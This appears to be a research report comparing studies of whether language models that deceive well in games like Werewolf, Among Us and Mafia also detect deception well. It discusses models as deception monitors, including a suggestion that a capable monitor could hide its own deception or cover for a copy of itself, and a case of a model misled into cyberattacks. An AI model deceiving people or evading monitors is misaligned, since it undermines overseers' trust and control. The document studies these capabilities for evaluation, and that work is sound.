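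The calibration of the stated beliefs is also uncertain. In cross-play, players' probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by less than 2 percentage points on average, and Mirakhor concludes that models report their beliefs faithfully. But only 2 to 6 per cent of the predictions in that test were about an Impostor, which is hard to reconcile with the rules, under which at least a fifth of a Crewmate's fellow players start as Impostors. With so few Impostors, a player who gave everyone a 0 per cent chance of being one would be off by only 2 to 6 points. In self-play, where the proportion of Impostors was realistic, the average error was about 11 points.

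This means the evidence for accurate self-reports is weaker than it looks, but it doesn't make the detecting scores useless. When Mirakhor replaced stated beliefs with the probabilities that the open models assigned to answering "yes" or "no", the main correlations changed by no more than 0.04.

### Detection improved with size

Among the open models in self-play, the average detecting score is 0.80 for those with 3 to 4 billion parameters, 0.79 for those with 8 billion and 0.83 for those with 26 to 70 billion. The corresponding deceiving scores are −0.050, −0.031 and −0.099. Larger models therefore seem to be better at detecting, though only at the upper end of the size range, and worse at deceiving.

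The apparent decline in deceiving has the same problem as the correlation, because larger Impostors faced larger Crewmates. In cross-play, which is a fairer test, Mirakhor still finds that detecting improves with the size of open models while deceiving does not. In self-play, the most capable commercial models weren't clearly better deceivers than the smaller ones either (−0.096 and −0.082).

If this is right, general ability doesn't raise the two scores together in AmongUs-X, unlike in Mini-Mafia, where the small models scored below average on both. One possible reason is that the AmongUs-X software helps models lie. A larger model might be better at inventing a consistent alibi, but the software gives even the smallest model one that fits the map and its list of pretended tasks.

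### Ten models in Werewolf

Foaster's tournament has no map or tasks, so a wolf has to rely almost entirely on talking. It began with seven models, each of which met every other in ten games, five on each side. Three more models have since received ratings:

| Model | Rating as wolf | Rating as villager |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1508 | 1476 |
| Grok 4 Fast Reasoning | 1242 | 1219 |
| Kimi-K2-0905 | 1172 | 1162 |
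| Kimi-K2 | 1168 | 1091 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1163 | 1360 |
| Grok 4 | 1134 | 1312 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1107 | 1239 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1103 | 1273 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1077 | 1274 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 931 | 1030 |

Foaster publishes the ratings without correlating them. Pearson's r, calculated here from the table, is 0.70, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.92. This correlation is close to the Mini-Mafia result, but Spearman's ρ is only 0.22.

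The gap between the two coefficients comes from GPT-5, which is best at both roles by a wide margin, and GPT-OSS-120B, which is worst at both. Without GPT-5, r falls to 0.41. Without either model, it is −0.32, with an interval from −0.84 to +0.50. Both models come from OpenAI, so their effect on the correlation could be explained by a difference in general ability but not by a difference between developers.

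The negative figure for the remaining eight models is weak evidence of a trade-off. With 30 to 45 games in each role, a rating has a standard error of roughly 50 to 65 points. The eight models' wolf ratings have a standard deviation of only 52 points, so luck could account for all the differences in those ratings. Their villager ratings vary more, with a standard deviation of 85. GPT-5 played both sides better than the rest and GPT-OSS-120B played both worse, but we can't tell from these ratings how the two skills are related among the models in between.

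A comparison of two versions of the same model weakly suggests that the skills can develop separately. Kimi-K2-0905 is rated 71 points higher as a villager than the earlier Kimi-K2, but only 4 points higher as a wolf. As a villager, it got a wolf voted out on the first day in 45 per cent of its games, compared with 27.5 per cent for the earlier version. The difference in ratings is small enough to be chance, and the two versions may not have faced the same opponents.

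A wolf's rating also depends on choosing whom to kill at night, so Foaster published a more direct measure of manipulation for the first seven models. This is how often the village votes out a villager instead of a wolf when the model plays the wolves. GPT-5's rate was about 93 per cent on both the first and second day. From the first day to the second, the rate fell from 60 to 44 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 53 to 30 for Kimi-K2, and from 14 to zero for GPT-OSS-120B.

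If the village voted at random on the first day, it would remove a villager 60 to 67 per cent of the time, depending on whether anyone had died in the night. GPT-5 was the only model whose wolves clearly did better than this.

The first-day figures correlate with the villager ratings at 0.83 (interval 0.21 to 0.97). GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B again have a large influence on this correlation, but it suggests that the positive relationship in Werewolf doesn't depend only on night kills or other moves that involve no persuasion.

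The transcripts help explain how a model could be good at one role and less good at the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the second-best villager, was quick to notice when two players made the same accusation at the same time. As a wolf, though, it sometimes revealed things that no villager could know. In one game it announced that the wolves had attacked Diana, and the villagers, played by GPT-5, voted it out.

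Grok 4 was a strong villager once the facts were known, but it tended to trust players who sounded calm and organised. When GPT-5, playing a wolf, campaigned for mayor by promising structure and accountability, Grok 4 trusted it and turned against the real Seer. The same organised manner also served GPT-5 as a villager, when it asked everyone for evidence and announced in advance how it would break ties.

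These examples show possible mechanisms but don't show how common those mechanisms are. Foaster's written profiles of the models are less reliable than the transcripts. The profiles of Grok 4 and GPT-5 mini as wolves begin with the same description and share several later passages, even though the two models are supposed to have distinct styles.

### Many games with one model

*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* covers 1,100 games of Among Us, 100 for each of 11 combinations of Crewmates and Impostors, but Llama 3.2 played every role. The study can show how that model behaves on each side, but not whether models that are better at deceiving are also better at detecting deception.

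Impostors won more often than Crewmates in these games, the reverse of the overall result in AmongUs-X. The model may explain part of the difference. Llama-3.2-3B was the only one of Mirakhor's 21 models whose Impostors won most of their self-play games (60 per cent). The ratio of Impostors to Crewmates also matters, since some of the 1,100 games had three Impostors and five Crewmates.

Impostors mostly hedged or gave vague answers, and rarely told outright lies. They became more deceptive under social pressure, but this was not reliably associated with winning. The amount of talking made little difference either. Crewmates won more often when they voted more players out.

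The same paper says earlier work showed that reasoning models are often good at deceiving but lag behind at detecting deception. It bases this partly on "Deception Elo", a rating from a previous Among Us experiment. This lag is again a difference in average skill, so it doesn't show whether models that are better at deceiving are also better at detecting.

### The results side by side

The table includes Mini-Mafia and *LieCraft*, the game where models choose whether to cooperate or defect. The correlations for Mini-Mafia and Werewolf are new calculations from published results.

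| Study | Models and games | Deceiving score | Detecting score | Correlation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmongUs-X, self-play (Mirakhor) | 21 models, 1,920 games | Fall in Crewmates' suspicion | Accuracy of stated beliefs | −0.75 | Impostors face their own copies |
| AmongUs-X, cross-play (Mirakhor) | 20 models, 6,798 games | Same | Same | With ratings only: deceiving +0.22, detecting +0.81 | Few of the possible pairings |
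| Werewolf (Foaster) | 10 models, 210 games in the first round | Rating as wolf | Rating as villager | +0.70 (Spearman +0.22) | Two models produce most of the correlation |
| Mini-Mafia | 10 models, 14,000 games | Standardised wins as mafioso | Standardised wins as villager | +0.65 | Few models |
| *LieCraft* | 12 models, over 1,000 games | Success when defecting | Score for accusations | Positive | Models choose when to deceive |
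| Among Us (*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*) | 1 model, 1,100 games | Wins and types of statement | Wins and ejections | Not possible | No variation between models |

Mini-Mafia and Werewolf are the most relevant games for testing whether deceiving and detecting deception go together, because they score both roles mainly against other models. The two abilities are positively correlated in both games, but neither game has enough models to separate a skill specific to deception from general ability. The results in *LieCraft* also suggest a positive correlation.

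The self-play result from AmongUs-X is based on more models than any of these, but its sign is only weak evidence about the underlying skills. The games with Llama 3.2, the results from *WOLF*, and the comparison of GPT-4o with human Mafia players show only average levels.

The most useful missing result is the correlation between deceiving and detecting scores in AmongUs-X cross-play. Mirakhor has already calculated both scores for the 20 models, so calculating the correlation would require no new games.

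## Why the correlation differs between games

Models that deceive well also tend to detect well in Mini-Mafia and in Foaster's Werewolf tournament, but in AmongUs-X the correlation was −0.75. These studies used different models, scores and opponents, so the difference in results may have little to do with the games themselves. A fair comparison would have the same models play several games, both as deceivers and as detectors. He and colleagues ran a tournament of this kind, but no published study appears to report the correlation in each game for a single set of models.

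### Ten models in 22 games

He and colleagues had ten models play six hidden-role games, four bluffing games, six simple strategy games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, four economic games, and two games about forming alliances. Three of the models are commercial (GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini), and seven are open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. In the hidden-role games, one model filled every seat on a team and a different model played the other team, so no model had to fool copies of itself. Each model played each hidden-role game 54 times, 27 times on each side, and got one rating for the majority side and one for the minority side.

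The six hidden-role games are Werewolf, Resistance, Spyfall, Chameleon, Insider and Undercover. In Insider, the group has to find a secret word by asking yes-or-no questions. One player already knows the word and steers the others towards it, and afterwards the group votes on who that player was. In Undercover, four players receive one word and two receive a similar one, such as "telescope" and "microscope". Players aren't told which group they are in, so the two in the minority first have to work out that they are.

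A model's two ratings can be far apart. In Resistance, GPT-5-mini has the highest rating of the ten models as a loyal player (1296) but a middling one as a Spy (1076). Of the teams it proposes, 43 per cent contain a Spy, compared with 79 per cent of random teams. Qwen2.5-3B is also middling as a Spy (1050), but it has the lowest rating as a loyal player (603). It approves 22 per cent of teams with a Spy and only 7 per cent of teams without one. If we count rejecting a team with a Spy as a hit, d′ is about −0.7 for Qwen2.5-3B and about 1.1 for GPT-5-mini.

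The two ratings differ by more than 100 points in 37 of the 60 combinations of model and game. He and colleagues conclude that models differ in whether they are better in deceiving or detecting roles, even within one game. A gap that was the same for every model would not affect the correlation. But in Resistance the gap ranges from 220 points in favour of the loyal side to 447 in favour of the Spies, and variation that large makes a strong correlation less likely.

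### The correlation in each game

The correlations in this section are new, approximate calculations. *Social Gym and SPARTAN* (2026), an early draft of the same study, gives seven of the models one rating per game, combining both sides. Another early version gives the gap between each model's deceiving and detecting ratings. Adding half the gap to the combined rating approximates the deceiving rating, and subtracting half approximates the detecting rating. For the two Resistance examples above, the results are within 40 points of the ratings in the current version.

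The draft also gives slightly different gaps for six of the models, which provide a second estimate. A third estimate replaces the detecting rating with how often a model on the majority side votes for a hidden opponent, a more direct measure from the current version. Resistance has no such vote, so the measure for that game is how often a leader proposes a team without a Spy.

| Game | Two ratings, seven models | 95 per cent interval | Two ratings, six models | Deceiving rating and votes, seven models |
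|---|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | +0.84 | +0.22 to +0.98 | +0.93 | +0.72 |
| Resistance | −0.02 | −0.76 to +0.74 | +0.10 | +0.07 |
| Spyfall | −0.19 | −0.82 to +0.66 | −0.84 | +0.60 |
| Chameleon | −0.08 | −0.79 to +0.72 | +0.32 | +0.39 |
| Undercover | −0.02 | −0.76 to +0.75 | −0.31 | +0.13 |
| Insider | −0.02 | −0.76 to +0.74 | −0.07 | +0.41 |

Only Werewolf has a clearly positive correlation in all three columns, but GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o account for much of it. Without those two, the first figure falls from 0.84 to 0.42. Spyfall's correlation ranges from −0.84 to +0.60 depending on which version of the gaps and which detecting score we use, so we can't conclude much about Spyfall from its sign.

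The method probably makes the correlations in the first two columns too negative. If a model's gap is overstated by 100 points, its estimated deceiving rating rises by 50 and its detecting rating falls by 50, which looks like a trade-off between the two skills. This error doesn't affect the votes, and all six correlations that use them are positive. That result is also uncertain, because with the draft's gaps and six models, the correlation between the deceiving rating and votes is −0.26 in Spyfall and −0.10 in Undercover.

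Noise in the ratings also affects the correlation. In the early versions, each model played each game only about 30 times, or about 15 times per side. At a win rate of 50 per cent, that gives a standard error of roughly 90 points. The seven estimated deceiving ratings in Spyfall have a standard deviation of only 58 points, which can be smaller than the standard error because the fitting method pulls ratings towards the average. Luck could easily account for that spread, so any correlation with these ratings mostly reflects luck.

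Averaging over the games should cancel much of this noise. He et al. give all ten models a combined rating for the hidden-role games and an average gap across the six games. Applying the same method to these figures gives a correlation of +0.76 between deceiving and detecting, with an interval from 0.25 to 0.94. Models that do well as deceivers over the whole set therefore also tend to do well as detectors, so the weak correlations within single games don't mean that the models' strengths in the two roles are unrelated.

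General ability could explain why the correlation differs between games. Hidden-role ratings closely follow scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Ratings in the economic games don't, with rank correlations of −0.05 and 0.05. Controlling for MMLU-Pro lowers the correlation between deceiving and detecting from 0.76 to 0.32, while controlling for GPQA lowers it only to 0.66. The intervals for both adjusted correlations include zero. The two results differ partly because GPT-5-mini scores far above the other models on GPQA.

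### How often chance would produce a sign flip

With so few models, we should expect the measured correlation to be positive in one game and negative in another, even if the true correlation is the same in every game.

If the true correlation were 0.2 in all six games and ten models played each one, the standard error on Fisher's scale would be 1 / √7, or 0.38. The true value, about 0.20 on that scale, would be only about 0.54 standard errors above zero, so the measured correlation in any one game would be negative about 30 per cent of the time. If the errors in the six games were independent, the chance of at least one negative correlation would be 1 − 0.70⁶, or about 88 per cent.

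A stronger true correlation or a larger number of models makes a negative result less likely, but still possible. With a true correlation of 0.5 and ten models, at least one of the six games will show a negative correlation about 37 per cent of the time. With a true correlation of 0.2 and 100 models, this will happen about 13 per cent of the time.

The errors are unlikely to be fully independent when the same models play every game. A model that is unusually good at deceiving and poor at detecting may lower all six correlations at once. If the games shared all their errors, the six correlations would have the same sign, and the chance of a negative one would stay at 30 per cent. For a true correlation of 0.2, the chance of at least one negative correlation is therefore between 30 and 88 per cent.

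### Testing whether the games differ

Counting signs wastes information, because it treats −0.02 the same as −0.80. A heterogeneity test asks whether the correlations are further apart than sampling error would make them. It has four steps:

1. Convert each game's correlation to Fisher's z.
2. Give each game a weight of n − 3, where n is its number of models, and calculate the weighted average z̄.
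3. Calculate Q = Σ(n − 3)(z − z̄)².
4. Compare Q with the chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of games.

If all the games have the same true correlation, Q will average about k − 1. With six games, Q has to exceed 11.07 to be significant at the 5 per cent level.

In the table's first column, Werewolf has a z of 1.21 and the other five games have values between −0.19 and −0.02. With each game given a weight of 4, the average is 0.15 and Q is 5.5 (p ≈ 0.36), so the test finds no clear difference between the games. The six-model figures give some evidence that Werewolf and Spyfall differ. Werewolf is at +0.93 and Spyfall at −0.84, which raises Q to 13.1 (p ≈ 0.02). That evidence disappears when we measure detection by whom the models vote for (Q = 2.1, p ≈ 0.84).

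Werewolf's correlation of 0.84 has a p-value of about 0.02 when tested alone, but we noticed it only because it was the largest of six. Multiplying the p-value by six, a standard correction for this kind of selection, raises it to about 0.11.

The test also treats each game as if it had a separate set of models. When the same models play every game and their errors are similar, Q comes out too small and the test can miss real differences. It would be better to draw ten models at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, recalculate all six correlations, and repeat this thousands of times to see how much the differences between games vary.

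Another problem is low statistical power. With ten models in each of two games, correlations of +0.48 and −0.48 would only just differ significantly, so failing to find a difference is weak evidence that the games are alike.

A significant result can also come from a study's design rather than from the game. The test gives a Q of 25 for AmongUs-X (−0.75, 21 models), Foaster's Werewolf (+0.70, ten models) and Mini-Mafia (+0.65, ten models), when 6 would be significant. Sampling error can't explain that difference, but the design of AmongUs-X might, because it pitted models against their own copies, which can turn a positive correlation into a strongly negative one.

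Changing the prompt can also change the results within a single game, as the test in Mini-Mafia showed. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* describes replacing the whole prompt as an extreme case that gives an upper bound on this sensitivity, but when two games use different prompts, some of the difference between their results will come from the prompts.

### When the deceivers win without deceiving

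If the games do differ, one likely reason is that the deceiving side can sometimes win without fooling anyone. The clearest example is Resistance, where a Spy must be on a team to sabotage its mission. Most of the open models choose teams about as well as a random draw, so about four in five of their teams contain a Spy. Against these models, a poor liar will often get the same chance to sabotage as a brilliant one. Ratings as a Spy will then reflect little of a player's skill at lying, so they are unlikely to correlate strongly with skill at detecting deception.

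Chameleon has a similar problem, because the majority often reveals the secret word that a caught Chameleon needs to guess. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never give the word as their clue, but they say it during the discussion in 70 and 96 per cent of their games respectively, usually while explaining why somebody's clue fits. A caught Chameleon guesses correctly 63 per cent of the time when somebody has said the word, compared with 15 per cent when nobody has.

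The majority's rating in Chameleon therefore partly measures how well a model keeps secrets. GPT-4o puts 57 per cent of its votes on the Chameleon, the second-highest share of the ten models, but it ties for last on the majority side in the approximate ratings. This helps explain why the correlation in Chameleon is −0.08 with ratings and +0.39 with votes. He and colleagues point out that their instructions don't warn the majority that the Chameleon reads the discussion, so a better prompt might change the result.

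Chameleon is also so easy for the deceiver that the models' scores leave little to rank them by. When each model played against itself, the Chameleon won 90 to 100 per cent of the time.

### When poor play exposes the deceiver

Skill at detecting deception seems to carry over between most of the games. Across the ten models, the share of votes for a hidden opponent in Werewolf correlates at 0.96 with the share in Undercover, 0.71 with Chameleon and 0.70 with Spyfall. It also correlates at 0.60 with choosing teams without a Spy in Resistance. The correlation with Insider, however, is −0.40. These are again new calculations from the published voting rates.

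The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, causes this reversal. In Werewolf, it puts 16 per cent of its votes on a wolf, far below the 43 per cent expected by chance. In Insider, it puts 75 per cent of its votes on the Insider, much more than any other model. Without Qwen3-1.7B, the correlation between the two games rises to about 0.15.

In the transcripts, Qwen3-1.7B asks such poor questions that only 16 per cent get a "yes", compared with 39 to 71 per cent for the other models. The other players can't find the word, so the Insider has to name it, and in 80 per cent of these games the Insider is the only player to guess correctly. One player then accuses the Insider, and the rest copy the accusation word for word. GPT-5-mini's players find the word together, so a correct guess doesn't give anyone away. They catch the Insider in only 26 per cent of the games in which somebody finds the word, compared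 with 76 per cent for Qwen3-1.7B's players.

A game can produce a negative correlation between deceiving and detecting even when the two share a skill. In the earlier model, the correlation between the two scores is (a × b) + (g × h), where a and b are the effects of the shared skill on deceiving and detecting, and g and h are the effects of general ability on each. In a game like Insider, h can be negative because playing the main task well makes the deceiver harder to spot. If a and b are both 0.4, g is 0.7 and h is −0.4, the correlation is 0.16 − 0.28, or −0.12.

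### What players can learn from talk

Games also differ in how much of the evidence comes from what players say. He et al. tested this by replaying Werewolf and Resistance with the same models, seats and roles but no discussion. The wolves' win rate rose from 56 to 73 per cent in Werewolf. The Spies' win rate rose from 59 to 70 per cent in Resistance, where players can still see who proposed and approved each team and which missions failed.

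Discussion in Werewolf had a much larger effect for the strongest model, GPT-5-mini, whose villagers won 96 per cent of games with it and 30 per cent without it. Without discussion, the Seer can't tell the others what it has learned, and their votes were no better than random. Removing discussion also removes a chance to reason before voting, so in a third version each player wrote out its thoughts in private. GPT-5-mini's villagers still won only 22 per cent of games, so the benefit came from hearing the other players.

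This may be why Werewolf has the strongest correlation. Discussion gives capable models a large advantage. Without it, the gap between the best and worst Werewolf ratings shrank from 725 points to 232, and a smaller gap would tend to weaken the correlation. Discussion also helps both sides in related ways, since a wolf has to make its story fit what the villagers know. But the experiment measured win rates and overall ratings, so a direct test of this explanation would need to compare the correlation between deceiving and detecting with and without discussion.

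An experiment with written advice gives more direct evidence that a single habit can link the two roles in one game but not in another. GPT-5-mini wrote strategy notes from the rules of each game and revised them twice, and the researchers then gave the notes to one side at a time. The Werewolf notes recommended voting for a player just to see who would defend them. This advice hurt both sides. With the notes, the villagers' win rate fell from 63 to 40 per cent and the wolves' from 37 to 18. In Resistance, the notes told Spies to sabotage every mission they were both on, which exposed them. The Spies' win rate fell from 33 to 2 per cent when they had the notes, while the loyal side's stayed at 67 per cent when it had them.

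If models differ in habits like these, success at deceiving and success at detecting deception will be correlated in Werewolf but not in Resistance. The cause of this pattern would be a tactic rather than a general skill at either task.

Better advice could also help one side without the other. In an earlier experiment, GPT-5 wrote a playbook after ten games of Werewolf against itself. The playbook raised its win rate as a wolf from 37 to 70 per cent but barely changed its win rate as a villager (63 per cent before, 60 after). A revised playbook raised the villager win rate to 87 per cent, while the wolf win rate fell back to 37. Each figure comes from only 30 games, so the standard errors are up to 9 percentage points. The changes are still large enough to suggest that a model can improve in one role without improving in the other, at least in the short term.

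### Team size and who knows the secret

The number of players doesn't explain much of the difference. Werewolf and Undercover both have two deceivers among six players, yet their correlations are +0.84 and −0.02. The correlations for the games with a single deceiver (Spyfall, Chameleon and Insider) don't form a separate group either. Six games are too few to rule out some effect of team size, especially as they differ in many other ways.

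The estimated correlation is no higher, on average, in games where the deceiver knows less than the majority (Spyfall, Chameleon and Undercover) than in games where the deceiver knows more (Werewolf, Resistance and Insider). We might expect it to be higher, because a deceiver who knows less has to make inferences much as a detector does. With votes as the detecting score, the average correlation is 0.37 when the deceiver knows less and 0.40 when the deceiver knows more. With the two ratings, the averages are −0.10 and 0.27, respectively.

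Undercover shows how deceiving and detecting deception could still be one skill, because deceiving well in that game depended directly on inferring what others knew. GPT-5-mini was the only model that worked out the majority's word when playing as an Undercover and started describing it instead of its own. In one game its word was "microscope", but after another player mentioned an observatory, it said it would take its object there to study the sky. Undercovers that blended in this way were eliminated in the first round 19 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for those that kept describing their own word.

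But few models managed to blend in, so there is little variation in deceiving to measure. Ratings as an Undercover run only from 781 to 995, while ratings on the majority side run from 815 to 1521. With 27 games per side, luck alone would be expected to spread the ratings of ten equally good deceivers over about 205 points, and the actual range is 214. A better test of the idea would need models that can all blend in, but not equally well.

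### Games with calculable odds

The bluffing games give the clearest evidence that different games favour different models. He and colleagues found that models' rankings in these games correlate at only 0.47 with their overall rankings. Noise can't explain that, because rankings from random halves of the bluffing games agree closely enough to allow a correlation of about 0.95. In the bluffing games, Gemma3-4B ranks third and the much larger Gemma3-27B ranks last. The median model also rates only 32 points above a player that moves at random, compared with 205 points in the hidden-role games.

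These ratings can't show whether deceiving and detecting are correlated in bluffing games, because every player does both and gets a single rating. But they show why a correlation found in Werewolf might not hold in those games. When a player can only choose from a fixed set of claims, talking well matters less and calculating odds or comparing payoffs matters more.

In Sheriff of Nottingham, merchants declare what is in their bags and may smuggle contraband or offer a bribe, and the Sheriff decides which bags to inspect. A bribe strongly suggests contraband, which is in 85 per cent of bags with a bribe and 29 per cent of the others. But GPT-5-mini inspects only 20 per cent of bags with a bribe and 36 per cent of the rest. It may have failed to connect bribes with contraband, or it may have taken the bribes for the gold. Taking a bribe earns the Sheriff slightly more gold than an inspection,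 but it lets the smuggler gain even more, which matters because the game ranks players by their gold.

Qwen3-1.7B, the weakest model overall, ranks first in Sheriff. It smuggles goods in 2 per cent of its bags. It inspects 84 per cent of other players' bags that come with a bribe and 79 per cent of those that don't, so it hardly distinguishes between them. Being honest and suspicious of everyone is a good strategy in this game, but it takes no skill at deceiving or detecting deception. A correlation based on results in Sheriff would partly measure how well each model's habits happen to suit the payoffs.

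Calculable odds can also make deception hard to identify. In poker, a player who bets on a weak hand may be bluffing or may have misjudged the hand, and the bets look the same either way. *Poker Arena* (2026) therefore has a language model read the player's reasoning and judge whether the bluff was intentional. That judgment makes up 25 per cent of the bluffing score. Another 40 per cent depends on how often all opponents folded, and 20 per cent on whether the shared cards made a bluff plausible. The remaining 15 per cent appears to reward calling other players' bluffs. If so, the bluffing score partly measures detection, and part of any correlation with a separate detection score would come from that overlap.

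### Reluctance to lie in some settings

Willingness to deceive varied greatly between settings in *LieCraft*, and this variation could also make the correlation differ between games. If the best detectors are the most reluctant to lie in one setting, the correlation there could be negative even though it is positive elsewhere.

This may affect comparisons between hidden-role games, but that is much less certain. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, more than 90 per cent of the deception in Among Us was equivocation, meaning vague or misleading statements, and only about 2 per cent was outright falsehood. A model that usually equivocates might do well in open discussion, where it can avoid a direct answer, but in Coup or Liar's Dice it has to make specific claims that are either true or false.

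That would be a good reason for scores for deceiving to differ between games, but the evidence comes from a single model, Llama 3.2, and doesn't show why it was vague. Training may have made it avoid falsehoods, or it may be vague by habit. The statements were also difficult to classify, and two human coders agreed on 73 per cent of them. To separate reluctance to lie from lack of skill, researchers would need to have the same models play several games, tell them exactly when to lie in each, and see whether the correlations still differ.

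## Evaluating the two capabilities separately

Even if further studies confirm that the true correlation between deceiving and detecting is 0.65, the value observed in Mini-Mafia, one score would still be a poor guide to the other for any particular model. If both scores follow a normal distribution, about 27 per cent of the models that deceive better than average would detect worse than average. Knowing a model's deceiving score would narrow the likely range of its detecting score by only about a quarter.

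Even a perfect correlation would leave open whether the best detector in a group is good enough to use as a monitor.

### What each score is for

The deceiving score bears on the harm a model could do by misleading users, overseers or other agents. The detecting score bears on whether the model could monitor other models for deception, and on how easily others could mislead it. A misled model may do harm without deceiving anyone. *AVCORP* cites a case in which Anthropic's model Claude carried out cyberattacks after the attackers told it that it worked for a legitimate cybersecurity firm testing defences.

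A model that scores high on both deceiving and detecting deception, as DeepSeek V3.1 did in Mini-Mafia, could be an effective monitor. But it may also be able to use the signs by which it detects lies to hide its own deception or cover for a copy of itself. A developer who used it as a monitor would need to check its verdicts, for example with planted cases where the answer is known.

Claude Sonnet 4 was a good deceiver and a poor detector in the same game. An evaluator who had tested only its detection might have concluded that it posed little risk. A model like this can also spread other agents' errors, because it argues well for claims that it has failed to check. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) saw something similar among honest players in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*. Villagers played by Qwen3-4B had a win rate of 21 per cent,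 which fell to 12 per cent when they were told to plan how to influence the others and rose to 34 per cent when they were also told to work out who the wolves were.

Most developers would prefer a monitor that detects deception well but deceives poorly. No model in Mini-Mafia fit that description, since every model that was below average at deceiving was also below average at detecting. An evaluator who finds one should check why it deceives poorly. If it can deceive but tends not to, a different prompt or further training could change that.

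Llama 3.1 8B scored low on both deceiving and detecting deception. Its own lies are a minor concern, but it could still do damage if it had access to important systems and acted on whatever other agents told it.

### Would a test of general ability be enough?

A study of misleading advice gives good reason to doubt that a single test of general ability would predict both deceiving and detecting deception well enough. The case for such a test is that general tests are easy to run and, in *SOCIALGYM*, correlate with ratings in hidden-role games at 0.76 to 0.81.

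In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Oktar and colleagues (2026) used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto goal squares. Pushing a box into the wrong corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. One language model chose the moves while another gave advice. The researchers gave the adviser a correct solution from a planning program, so that its advice didn't depend on its own puzzle-solving. They told it either to help the player or to make the player fail. In a third condition, the adviser was again malicious, but the player knew it might be.

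Each of five models played ten puzzles alone and with every model, including itself, as adviser. Persuasion is the share of cases in which the adviser changed the result in the intended direction. Vigilance, which runs from −1 to 1, is the share of cases in which the player followed good advice or resisted bad advice, minus the share in which it did the opposite. Both measures leave out cases where the advice could not have made a difference. The table gives the results for malicious advice when the player had no warning.

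| Model | Puzzles solved alone | Persuasion | Vigilance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 98% | 0.55 | −0.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 0.61 | −0.42 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 58% | 0.59 | −0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28% | 0.43 | −0.36 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast were almost equally good at solving the puzzles without an adviser. Their vigilance scores imply that, with a malicious adviser, GPT-5 still solved 88 per cent and Grok only 24 per cent. A warning raised these figures to about 98 and 44 per cent. A test of puzzle-solving alone would not have revealed this very large difference in how easily the models could be misled. Puzzle-solving is narrower than general ability, but it is the ability most relevant to this task.

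Robinson and colleagues conclude that performance, persuasion and vigilance are separable, but their evidence for separating persuasion from vigilance is weaker than their evidence for separating performance from vigilance. GPT-5 was the best at both misleading others and resisting misleading advice, while Grok was second-worst at misleading others and worst at resisting misleading advice. Across the five models, the two scores in the table correlate at 0.73 (calculated for this report, with an interval from −0.43 to 0.98). Without GPT-5, the correlation is −0.36. The study therefore supports testing vigilance separately from task performance, but it can't show whether good deceivers are also vigilant.

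Claude Sonnet 4's low persuasion score is also hard to interpret, because it sometimes gave helpful hints when the researchers told it to mislead. It may have refused to mislead or misunderstood the puzzle.

An older study shows that ranking models by general ability can even put them in the wrong order. In *An Assessment of Model-on-Model Deception*, Heitkoetter, Gerovitch and Newhouse (2024) had GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Llama-2 argue for wrong verdicts on answers to exam questions. Each model then judged the answers with and without these arguments. The arguments reduced GPT-3.5's accuracy from nearly 70 per cent to about 20 per cent, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

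More capable models resisted the arguments somewhat better. A model's accuracy on the questions correlated with how rarely the arguments changed its answers, at 0.45 or more in magnitude. But more capable models were less successful as deceivers (−0.87). GPT-3.5, the most capable, refused to argue for the wrong verdict in 15.8 per cent of a hand-checked sample, compared with about 5 per cent for the Llama models. Excluding refusals weakened the correlation to −0.46, so refusals explain much of the more capable models' apparent lack of skill at deceiving.

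With only four models, all long out of date, the exact correlations matter little. The prompts also told the deceivers to assume the verdict they were defending was right, so a model that believed its instructions wasn't lying. And the smallest Llama model often changed its answer after reading only "this answer is correct". The experiment was a better measure of how well models resist bad arguments than of how well they deceive.

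### Training one side and testing the other

Training a single model can test for a shared skill better than correlating scores across models. Models differ in size, developer and general ability, any of which could make the two scores rise together. If researchers train a copy of one model only to detect deception, and it also becomes better at deceiving, those differences can't explain the improvement. They would also need to train a second copy only to deceive, to test the reverse. A third copy would need to be trained for as long on an unrelated task, because any training might improve performance in both roles by making the model's messages more coherent.

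*AVCORP* comes close to the first half of this experiment. Its training examples take the viewpoint of an honest investigator in Avalon, and none contains an evil player's private reasoning. The best version of Qwen3-8B trained on them identified exactly the two evil players in 18 of 25 new games, up from 12 before training. Claude Opus 5.5 also managed 18, and GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16. In 20 games played by humans, the same version of Qwen3-8B succeeded in 7, up from 4 before training.

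The researchers did not have the trained detector play an evil role, so we don't know whether it had also become a better liar. They argue that the reasoning examples don't teach deception, but acknowledge that a model could learn to imitate the deceptive statements in the collection. Having the model play the evil side before and after training would test this and would take little extra work.

Zhang and colleagues trained separate copies of several small models either to infer hidden roles or to influence votes. Training to infer roles raised accuracy in Werewolf for all five models with results. In training to influence votes, the model played a Minion, who has to turn the other players' votes away from a werewolf. DeepSeek-7B gained the least at inferring roles (from about 29 to 38 per cent) and the most at steering votes (28.7 per cent). Qwen2.5-14B gained a lot at inferring roles (from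 47 to 65 per cent) but little at steering votes (3.2 per cent). A model's gain on one task thus seems to be a poor guide to its gain on the other. But the researchers didn't test each copy on the other task, the comparison that matters most here.

They also trained models in fixed Avalon roles, with a reward only for winning. Of the four roles, only the Assassin improved clearly. The Assassin is on the evil side but can win at the end by identifying Merlin, a good player with special knowledge. The trained Assassin said less and less during the game and relied on that final guess. An evaluator who counted its wins as successful deception would have mistaken better detection for better deception.

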